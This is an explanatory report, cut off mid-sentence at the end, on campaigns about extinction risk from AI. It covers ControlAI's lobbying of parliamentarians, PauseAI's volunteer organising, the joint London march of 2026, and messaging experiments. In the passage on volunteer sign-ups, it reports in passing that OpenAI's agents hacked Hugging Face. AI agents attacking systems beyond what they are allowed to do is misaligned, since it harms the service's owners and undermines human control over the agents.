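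She opens with the 2023 CAIS statement and its list of signers. If she began by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she would have to prove it without any standing as a scientist. The politician reads the list, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is there, and she can then explain what worries these people. She uses phrases that a politician can repeat later, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and so don't really understand how it works. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. She also brings newspaper articles and polls, including a ControlAI and YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

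Some politicians, like the critics of the CAIS statement, suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

Then García Martínez asks the politician to sign a fixed statement. ControlAI publishes the signers' names on its website, and its *Campaign Statement* invites other MPs and peers to have their "name and face" appear there. The signers range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and include two bishops and a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose. García Martínez treats a signature as much better evidence than a friendly meeting, since parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor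 that she has wasted their time.

ControlAI hopes signers will go on to speak publicly and then act in Parliament. It counts a public declaration only if it had already briefed the politician and the politician refers to AI extinction risk or to preventing artificial superintelligence (ASI). Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, put the British total at 21. They compare the process to a sales funnel, in which a company measures how many people move from each step to the next.

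### What the politicians sign

ControlAI opens the three-paragraph statement by repeating the CAIS warning about extinction, which it attributes to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies. It then separates specialised AI, which it credits with boosting growth, science, medicine and public services, from superintelligence, which it says "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, to secure the benefits and reduce the risks.

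This wording makes it fairly safe for politicians to sign a statement on a frightening subject. They only have to repeat well-known experts' warnings about extinction, without personally vouching for the risk. The national security language suits people who distrust campaigners but listen to generals, and the praise for specialised AI protects signers from accusations that they oppose technology. A Labour MP can sign without going against the party line, because the text asks the government to do something it has already promised.

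It also falls well short of what ControlAI wants, since it doesn't mention a ban. According to García Martínez's later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI moved the conversations on to prohibition once politicians understood the problem. A lobbyist who meets signers in person can go back and ask them for more, which the organiser of a mass petition can't easily do.

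When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and their staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez almost believed them, but kept the word because she thought a few early opinions were too little evidence for changing a central message. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. Most had agreed to a meeting about AI, so their signatures are weak evidence of how everyone else would react to the word.

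### How many signed, and how many of those briefed

ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. The list of signatories passed 100 names in December 2025. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) gave 112 supporters and more than 150 lawmakers briefed by 21 February. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, gave 125 signatories on 5 May. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the other three legislatures. On 30 July, Fortune (2026) still put the number at "more than 125".

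For February, the number of supporters was about 75% of the number of lawmakers briefed. This overstates the briefings' persuasiveness, because some politicians signed without a meeting. ControlAI's stricter figure, 48.5%, excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings held by May, the briefings produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so were obtained in other ways.

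According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to find because each had to take a position that no colleague had taken. Numbers then rose steadily until 40 or 50 had signed, when supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. She wrote in February 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the list was growing more slowly by then. It gained roughly 75 names between May and December 2025 and about 25 in the next five months. ControlAI may have put more effort into speeches and legislation, or it may have already reached the politicians who were easiest to persuade.

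### How the campaign compares with others

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, mainly on how many politicians each recruited per year and per full-time staff member working on politicians.

| Campaign and starting year | Main method | Support gained | Time | Staff working on politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Individual briefings | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
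| Zero Hour (2020), for a climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011), for an EU referendum | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Building a network of MPs | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022), against net-zero policies | Open letters by MPs | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
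| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | Online form and activists | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | Door-knocking | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK (1986), on international development | Cross-party groups and events | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005), for a climate law | Letter-writing and a coalition | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

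By this count ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each member of staff, which put it at or near the top on both measures. It also began with fewer advantages than the People's Pledge, which Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch and which called for a referendum that 61% of the public already wanted. Before ControlAI started, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator on any statement about extinction from AI, the US congressman Ted Lieu.

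However, the ranking depends on what one counts. The study counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and 125 signatures in the twenty months from then comes to 75 a year. The People's Pledge total includes only MPs, and ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months, or 35 a year, which is far behind the People's Pledge and level with Zero Hour. Zero Hour's figures also work out at 22 to 45 parliamentarians a year per staff member, so it may have been just as efficient as ControlAI.

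There are other reasons for caution. Both authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They relied partly on ControlAI's own data, and they can't tell how many politicians would have come to worry about AI anyway as news coverage grew. The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which records MPs' opinions but commits them to very little.

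Above all, legislators who sign have not voted for a law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. By the time of the study, ControlAI's campaign had led to two House of Lords debates in January 2026 and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it in March, but the Commons had not yet considered it.

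The government has shown no sign of changing its position. In December 2025 its technology department responded to the campaign by saying that AI was "already regulated", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. In September 2026 the government rejected a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked it to support, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

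### Why a small group might lobby alone

ControlAI talks to politicians and the public only about extinction from superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence would have serious downsides for governments, including lost economic and military advantages, and that governments will settle for half-measures unless they believe human survival is at stake. They think general dislike of AI won't be enough and may do harm. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before mid-2024 but has concentrated on extinction since the end of that year. It now considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting issues such as job losses or autonomous weapons.

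A coalition would have found it hard to keep the word "extinction" in its message. Every adviser in Parliament would have warned its members against the word, and at least one member would probably have insisted on removing it. Partners with their own supporters might also have wanted a line about jobs or children. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and give way on the rest. A single organisation can decide this quickly, but each partner in an alliance may consider a different part essential.

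Working alone also makes it easier to learn quickly. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch constant and experiments with the rest, often on parliamentary staff, who ask more questions and give franker answers. Miotti and colleagues say that a recent graduate can work on improving one number, such as the share of briefings that end in a signature. Organisations in a joint campaign could use the same figures, but they would first have to agree on them, and then on who deserved the credit.

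ControlAI also has to consider its reputation. It needs a Conservative peer and a left-wing Labour MP to appear on the same page, and García Martínez tells both the same thing because politicians notice when a message changes with the audience. If ControlAI lobbied jointly with a group that blocks roads or attacks one party, she would spend part of her 45 minutes explaining that group's behaviour. Hojnacki described this concern for a distinct identity.

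Still, ControlAI does not work entirely alone. García Martínez opens her briefings with a joint statement that CAIS organised, and Miotti and colleagues say it has helped them a lot. They add that politicians find a single signature from 2023 unconvincing, because they assume that people who expected everyone to die would keep saying so. ControlAI therefore benefits whenever other groups persuade experts to speak up again, even if the groups never plan anything together.

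### What it gives up

The clearest drawback is weak pressure from constituents. About a quarter of ControlAI's 200,000 email subscribers live in the UK, and they had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026. According to the study, those emails produced only five to ten signatures, at best one per thousand emails, while briefings produced roughly one for every two meetings. The emails may also have helped indirectly, since García Martínez thinks they made MPs more aware of the issue. By comparison, the Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and was backed by over 100 organisations. PauseAI argues that politicians won't act on a briefing without an organised constituency of that kind.

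ControlAI has also had little access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers and peers, though it did brief the prime minister's office. But ministers decide what most government bills contain, and a larger alliance that included, say, trade unions or former security officials might have reached them more easily.

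### Advertisements, online creators and letters

ControlAI also works to build public support itself, much of it through paid advertising. Miotti and colleagues report about 200 million views of its advertisements and other online material. They assume that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, so far fewer than 200 million people can have taken it in.

Online creators give ControlAI a much larger audience than its own YouTube channel does. The channel's videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a creator reached 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored reached 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, counted 14 such videos by January 2026, some paid and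 some unpaid, with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers combined.

ControlAI works with these creators but can't control what they believe. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the worry seriously. His doubts may make him more credible to viewers who distrust campaigners, but they also show that a sponsor can pay to reach a creator's audience without the creator agreeing with it. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, complained that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the debate and drawn policymakers away from AI's effects on civil rights.

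Viewers can use ControlAI's website to write to their representatives. About 30,000 people, most of them in the United States, have sent about 200,000 messages. That is nearly seven each, so the message total overstates the size of the movement. About 2% of subscribers respond when ControlAI emails them to ask for action. Around 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks. ControlAI has begun setting up local chapters, but Miotti and colleagues admit that it lacks the staff to organise its supporters properly.

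### Taking the method abroad

ControlAI regards Britain as a test of a method it can repeat elsewhere. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, which is good evidence that the approach doesn't depend on García Martínez's personal skill. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* is bolder than the British one and calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. It names Canada as the country to negotiate it, apparently a leftover from the Canadian text.

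The United States is harder. With little more than one full-time employee, ControlAI had met 18 of the 535 members of Congress by spring 2026, along with staff from over 90 offices. Miotti wrote that September in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had since shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. With $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would hire about 18 people to brief every member of Congress within three to six months, and would match the British effort in every other G7 country. They think this would give them roughly a 10% chance of securing an international ban, rising to 30% with $500 million. They admit both probabilities are mostly gut feeling, and commenters under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the estimate was 10% rather than 3% or 0.003%.

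These estimates rest on the belief that politicians fail to act mainly because nobody has explained the danger to them plainly. The high share of British politicians who sign after one meeting supports this. The British government's response counts against it, since ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and ministers had answered questions about superintelligence in the Lords. Information may be enough to persuade a backbencher to sign, but not to make a government give up something it wants.

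American opponents have also used ControlAI's involvement against its cause. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile commentary, portrayed an American bill to ban superintelligence as a British import because ControlAI had advised on it, and attacked the group's funding from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. ControlAI lobbies alone, so it does not have to defend partners, but it also lacks well-known American allies who could make the campaign look less foreign.

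## PauseAI's extinction-first organising and the joint London march of 2026

Unlike ControlAI, which starts with legislators, PauseAI starts with voters. In their 2026 post, da Rui and Fournes argue that experts already write good policy and lobbyists explain it well, but that legislators have little reason to act until an organised group of voters cares about extinction from AI. PauseAI has mostly tried to build that group by talking about extinction, but in February 2026 it held its largest protest to date jointly with people who worry about quite different things.

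### The voters PauseAI wants to organise

Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause. Leaders must expect to gain public support by signing. Experts and other influential people must broadly agree that pausing is the responsible course. Several major powers must want an agreement enough to make staying out unattractive. Someone must have worked out the technical rules in advance. Campaigners must be able to turn a sudden event, such as an AI accident, into political action before attention fades. PauseAI thinks it can help with public support, pressure on governments and responding to sudden events. It leaves expert agreement and technical rules mostly to others.

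The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that politicians take notice of movements that show worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI plans its work around this idea. Its email tool, Activoice, lets a supporter write to a representative in under a minute. These emails add numbers but show little commitment, so PauseAI also sends experienced volunteers to meet politicians in person.

The main evidence for the plan is that Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support when she spoke at the Brussels conference. This is a single remark, made at PauseAI's own event, and asking for public support can be a polite way of declining to act. Volunteers with PauseAI Australia have had similar experiences, though. At one volunteer's first meeting, a politician's adviser said that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending one letter.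 A few letters may have a large effect when nobody else is writing, although ControlAI's British supporters sent thousands of emails and gained it very few signatures.

Politicians can also act without pressure from voters. A commenter on the 2026 post cited a sudden executive ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which had no public movement behind it. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency. But he argued that a lasting, internationally coordinated pause needs organised pressure because it goes against the interests of a powerful industry. He added that one leader can undo another's sudden decision just as quickly. His narrower position is more plausible, but it means PauseAI's work matters more for keeping a pause in place than for getting governments to take a first step.

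### Money and volunteers

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026. Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's. In their post, da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October 2026. They estimated it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million, it could hire a policy director and more organisers and start chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, it could pay for advertising and lobbyists in several countries. Fournes later reported a donation that should keep PauseAI running for another two months.

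PauseAI UK also faced a funding gap. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and the global organisation could fund it only until the end of June 2026 because national chapters now have to raise their own money. PauseAI Australia, which is run by volunteers, said it would continue even if the global organisation stopped for a while.

In mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI. News events then brought in more volunteers than any campaign had. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reported that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By then PauseAI had groups in 17 countries. The surge fits its plan to have an organisation ready before a crisis arrives, but sign-ups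 don't show how many people will still be active six months later.

Far fewer people do regular work. After the February march, Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, estimated that about 20 volunteers each gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. He hopes for 10,000, which would let PauseAI UK lobby the way the American sugar industry does, with constituents calling and visiting every MP who deals with the subject. Miller put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at about 20% with his current staff, and 50% with a staff of ten.

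He has also described a second route, in which protests keep doubling about every seven months until a serious AI accident brings a million people onto the streets of Westminster and the prime minister opens negotiations. A commenter tried to work out how likely this was by multiplying three rough guesses:

- a 50% chance that protests go on doubling
- a 10% chance of an accident that multiplies turnout about a hundredfold
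- a 10% chance that the government then acts.

The product is 0.5%. Miller replied that the last two guesses are not independent, because a government is fairly likely to act after an accident on that scale. He put the chance of the accident at 30%. If the government's chance of acting were then, say, 50%, the product would be 7.5%. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, but they show that the case for a mass movement depends heavily on an event that PauseAI can't control.

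### What critics of the plan said

One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because the companies that matter are in the United States and China and PauseAI has no chapter in either (PauseAI US is a separate organisation). He guessed that a treaty would be three times more likely to go through if American policymakers started it than if Australians did. Australian volunteers answered that countries such as theirs trade with China and are on good terms with Washington, and that a proposal from a third country would look less like surrender to either side. Da Rui and Fournes also hope that one such country will convene the talks, as Britain did with the first AI safety summit.

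Another commenter relayed a worry that if amateurs gather many angry voters, skilled politicians or the AI companies may take control of them. The companies could, for example, set up a sham self-regulation body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and then block everyone's research except their own. Da Rui replied that PauseAI guards against this with one clear demand, which makes tampering easy to spot, and with a charter that lets the global organisation stop a chapter from using its name. Those rules bind PauseAI's members, but they wouldn't stop a government from announcing a weak treaty and calling it a pause.

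Other critics asked why a group with such a popular demand had so few supporters. FLI and ControlAI had both gathered far more names, and a commenter from the French centre CeSIA suspected that people who agreed with a pause did not want to be associated with PauseAI. Fournes said that signing a statement or joining a newsletter list is shallower support, and that PauseAI is looking for people who will win over their own friends and colleagues.

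The angriest exchange was about the shared name. One commenter accused Holly Elmore of PauseAI US of repeated personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and said the international federation should have been more open about how closely the two organisations had once been linked. An employee of PauseAI US defended her for telling people that working at AI companies is morally wrong. Another reader pointed out that disclaimers wouldn't help much, because the public will credit or blame both organisations for whatever either one does. The two groups therefore share reputational risk as allies would, although they haven't agreed on a plan.

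### How extinction moved to the front

PauseAI did not always lead with extinction. In 2025, an organiser at the global organisation explained why they had changed their mind after about a year of thought. They had expected people who joined for any reason to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often start caring about animals. More people would listen to a message about jobs or copyright, so leading with those issues seemed the faster way to grow.

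Recruiting on these other concerns was harder than expected. The organiser persuaded the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Some media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. The organiser concluded that everything PauseAI did should keep the threat of extinction "front-and-centre". Protests could still respond to current events, as long as they led back to extinction.

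The organiser's example was a London protest over promises Google DeepMind had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Al Jazeera's *مظاهرات ضد غوغل بسبب الذكاء الاصطناعي* described how PauseAI staged a mock trial, with a judge and jury, outside the company's offices. The group accused the company of neglecting safety tests and breaking its promise to be open about the role of outside testers. Google replied that it was committed to developing AI safely. The organiser doubted that these promises would decide humanity's fate, but passers-by could easily grasp a broken promise. The signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care about the broken promise.

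In August 2025 PauseAI UK followed up with an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, which more than 60 British politicians signed. *Time*'s article on the letter revealed that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI lists this among its achievements, though Google may have had other reasons.

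The failure with the artists is weak evidence that concrete harms don't recruit people. The organiser was not sure why it happened, and members of a group devoted to banning AI art may not have seen a pause on training larger models as a solution to their problem. Randomised tests of messages can separate such explanations better than a few campaigns can. PauseAI has also applied the new rule inconsistently. Its second campaign across several countries in 2026, "AI is not just coming for your job", used fear of unemployment to start conversations about extinction. In France, the campaign gained six partner organisations, held demonstrations in three cities and prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. PauseAI UK likewise uses job losses and autonomous weapons to lead people towards the subject of extinction. Unlike the copyright campaign, the jobs campaign warned in its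 slogan of something worse to come.

A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The chapter accepts these members but focuses on extinction when speaking to politicians and journalists.

### Two groups, one march

PauseAI UK planned the London march mainly with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harm AI already does. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Pull the Plug was founded at the end of 2025 by Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They want citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. In these assemblies, a small group of ordinary people hears from experts at length before making recommendations. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners did not have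 to choose between present harms and future dangers, and that the two sides needed to come together to have an impact.

Three smaller groups, Assemble, Mad Youth Organise and Blaksox, also helped organise the march. On 28 February 2026 the marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google, stopping for speeches. Afterwards they could eat, talk and take part in an assembly at a nearby church. The organisers shared a date, a route, a stage and an agreement with the police.

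PauseAI and Pull the Plug kept their demands separate. On its sign-up page, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, meaning they would stop if every other company and country did too and independent auditors checked. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would, so the march was aimed at the others, especially Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On a different sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies and warned that AI was stripping lives of creativity, security and connection.

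Miller had arranged this deliberately. He found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and easy to work with, but wanted PauseAI UK's message to stay focused on future AI. PauseAI advertised the event as both an "AI Safety March" and the "March Against the Machines", and afterwards called it the March for AI Safety in its account of the year.

No group had to give anything up under this arrangement, because one demand was for company heads and the other was for the government. The combined position was loose as a result. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised a statement issued after the march, which combined a shared line that AI should be "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public" with separate calls for binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research.

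### How many people came

A turnout of around 300 is much better supported than the "thousands of other people" reported by a volunteer who took part, in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). PauseAI (2026) announced on the day that more than 300 people had marched, and Miller later wrote of around 300. Transformer, whose reporter was there, estimated 300 at the peak and added that Pull the Plug put the total for the whole day, including the assembly, at 500. Even accounts linked to Extinction Rebellion differ, since a text headed "XR UK", which Salleh (2026) reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, gave a figure of nearly 300.

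The blog post *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by a marcher who fears extinction, also estimated that 300 people attended, with an 80% chance that the number was between 200 and 500. Miller warned that the crowd was too large to see all at once and that people came and went. Those problems could explain the difference between estimates of 300 and 500, but not an estimate in the thousands.

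The march was small for London by any of these counts. Still, according to PauseAI, it was the largest protest ever held about AI alone. It was far larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people according to Transformer and about 75 according to another account.

PauseAI's share of the growth is less clear. Miller said the two main groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 people for PauseAI. A commenter on the blog post guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Miller had included all 300 in the figures behind his claim that protests double every seven months. When a critic objected, he agreed that a joint march might overstate the trend, but pointed out that many people had come for both groups and that PauseAI's sign-ups were growing too.

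### Whether the alliance blurred the message

When Miller announced the march on an AI safety forum, he said that most people in the field liked broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings when one formed. A reader replied that many of them, including himself, feared that conflationary alliances could backfire.

Another reader made the objection more precise. For him, the main problem is to get people to understand four things:

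- AI systems are steadily becoming more capable.
- The companies really are trying to build something more capable than any human, partly by having AI improve itself.
- Nobody knows how to reliably control what such a system would want.
- Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

He said that listeners, even people who work at AI companies, easily start imagining a better chatbot. A speech about water use or stolen artwork gives them another reason to think about the AI they already know. He would feel differently if campaigners had a feasible policy that merely needed more supporters. But he thinks the policies that would help are radical, such as negotiating a pause with China or forbidding individuals to own more than eight advanced chips. He also thinks politicians will consider such policies only if they understand the danger fairly accurately.

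Miller's answer was that people with other worries add force to policy goals that both sides share. An illustrator who wants AI companies to stop taking her work and a programmer who fears extinction can both support slowing the companies down, and both add to the crowd that politicians see. Fournes made this argument to the marchers outside Google DeepMind, saying that people concerned about safety, labour, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. The argument works best when the shared goal is a specific measure. It was weaker in London, where the shared goal was binding citizens' assemblies, which might not decide to pause AI.

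The word "pause" meant different things to different marchers. PauseAI wants developers to stop until they know how to build powerful systems safely, which may never happen. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wanted society to "pause long enough for people to decide together what we are building". When a passer-by asked about her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare, surveillance and systems that nobody can govern. But these were hard to explain to a stranger, so she talked about data centres' use of electricity and water. In that conversation at least, the easier topic replaced the more frightening one, as critics of joint marches had predicted.

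*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* takes a similar view of the whole day. About half the placards its author saw were in PauseAI's colours and a third were Pull the Plug's, but the speeches affected the mood more. One speaker attacked monopolies and companies' duties to shareholders. Another objected to nuclear-powered data centres, which the author saw no reason to dislike. He heard a few references to extinction and liked Fournes's speech, but felt that by attending he had mostly supported general left-wing hostility to big technology companies. He might join another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised with a group he disliked. He is a friend of da Rui and showed her the post before publishing it, so he was unlikely to be looking for reasons to criticise PauseAI.

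Transformer's report partly supports this. Dr Rachael Kent, who had won a large legal case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI in her speech, and many people the reporter met talked about data centres or art. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, but one attendee complained that a PauseAI speaker hadn't mentioned extinction at all, an omission that can't be blamed on Pull the Plug.

Some marchers had the opposite complaint. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by a participant who distrusts predictions of doom, objected that speakers had praised AI as a transformative technology and relied on "doomer" rhetoric, which he considered the worst possible basis for a popular front. Both writers mainly noticed the speeches they disliked, so neither is a reliable guide to the programme as a whole. But a joint march may put off the most committed people on both sides, and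 neither PauseAI nor Pull the Plug has counted how many people it lost that way.

PauseAI has claimed that the alliance also changed minds. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the closing assembly. Two participants' accounts cast doubt on this. One replied that no convergence took place, and that people at each table of about eight shared their concerns before someone read out a list. The blogger's account matches. At his table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Another table agreed that users should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. Extinction came first in the final summary, but it was one of many items and was included partly because people who already believed in the danger had raised it.

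A full-time PauseAI volunteer still thought the march was worth repeating. In his view, turnout went up, the message lost little, and worries about people losing control over their lives lead naturally to worries about humanity losing control altogether. He also reminded the blogger that the march was for journalists and the general public, not for people who already study AI risk. PauseAI's branding helped reach that audience, because newspaper readers would have seen the demand for a pause without hearing the speech about monopolies. Da Rui and Fournes say that newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* illustrated articles about public concern over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause.

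PauseAI's message would not be perfectly clear even if it marched alone. One commenter remembered that the best speaker at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in 2024 had talked about Palestine. He thought protests attract experienced left-wing activists no matter who organises them.

### Separate marches by the end of 2026

The two groups did not repeat the joint march in 2026. PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street in September, after Coxon's resignation. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Only 681 volunteers joined PauseAI worldwide in its best week, so signing up must involve much less commitment than volunteering.

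On 21 November PauseAI UK held its own march from the BBC to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the crowd at "hundreds" and named no partner organisation. Miller had hoped the next big protest would be at least twice as large as February's, and his seven-month doubling time predicts about 730 people. A count of "hundreds" is too vague to compare with either figure.

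The message was clearer this time. Placards called AI an extinction threat, and the marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all talked about extinction or loss of control. One said cyber security was an important but separate concern. Marching without other groups probably helped, as did Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face attack, which had made the subject much more familiar than it was in February.

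Pull the Plug kept the name March Against the Machines and called its own march for 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's and starting from the same BBC building. It invited anyone concerned about AI to join. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons to come, and offered supporters places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student groups. It asked for regulation and democratic oversight, without mentioning extinction or a pause.

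Neither group has publicly explained the separate dates, but tactics may be one reason. Pull the Plug favours direct action, and in the autumn its members interrupted a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. PauseAI keeps its protests legal and had already broken with Stop AI over illegal ones. A difference in beliefs is a less complete explanation, because at least one Pull the Plug member also worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Emma, who filmed the interruption, joined after a summer of growing alarm about those risks, according to Formosa Deportiva.

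## What experiments and surveys say about extinction and concrete harms as messages

PauseAI chose to lead with extinction partly because a large group of artists had ignored its material, and some marchers in London thought other causes had drawn attention away from the subject. Each lesson comes from a single event, whose outcome could have had many causes. Researchers have since shown different messages about AI to thousands of people and compared the responses, which makes it easier to separate a message's effect from other influences.

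Two of these studies compared a range of harms, and extinction came last in both. Campaigners can easily read too much into that, because a message can succeed in several ways: it can make people concerned, make them willing to act, get them to act, or win their support for a policy. A nurse who worries that AI will escape human control may tell a researcher that she would sign a petition about it, but not sign when someone hands her one. Even if she signs, she may oppose banning superintelligence because she hopes it will cure her patients. An AI-risk organisation needs people who both support its policy and will act on it, but hardly any study measures the two together.

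### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Critics of the 2023 statements said that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

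In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's summary, that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more generally from the experiments that people should assume claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false unless someone shows otherwise.

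The result removes one reason for AI-ethics groups to keep away from groups like PauseAI, since their audience does not seem to care less about biased software after hearing about extinction. But the critics were also worried about politicians and funders, whose time and money are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software, even if its members care about both. An experiment on newspaper readers can't settle that part of the dispute, or show whether the extra worry about catastrophe lasts or leads anyone to act.

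### The case for talking about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes the most detailed argument against leading with extinction, although Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and their two co-authors fear extinction themselves. They advise campaigners to build public pressure around jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the AI-safety marketing group. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All three organisations do work that the paper recommends, or something close to it, so its conclusions suit their business interests as well as their beliefs.

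They think that three features of human psychology get in the way of warnings about extinction:

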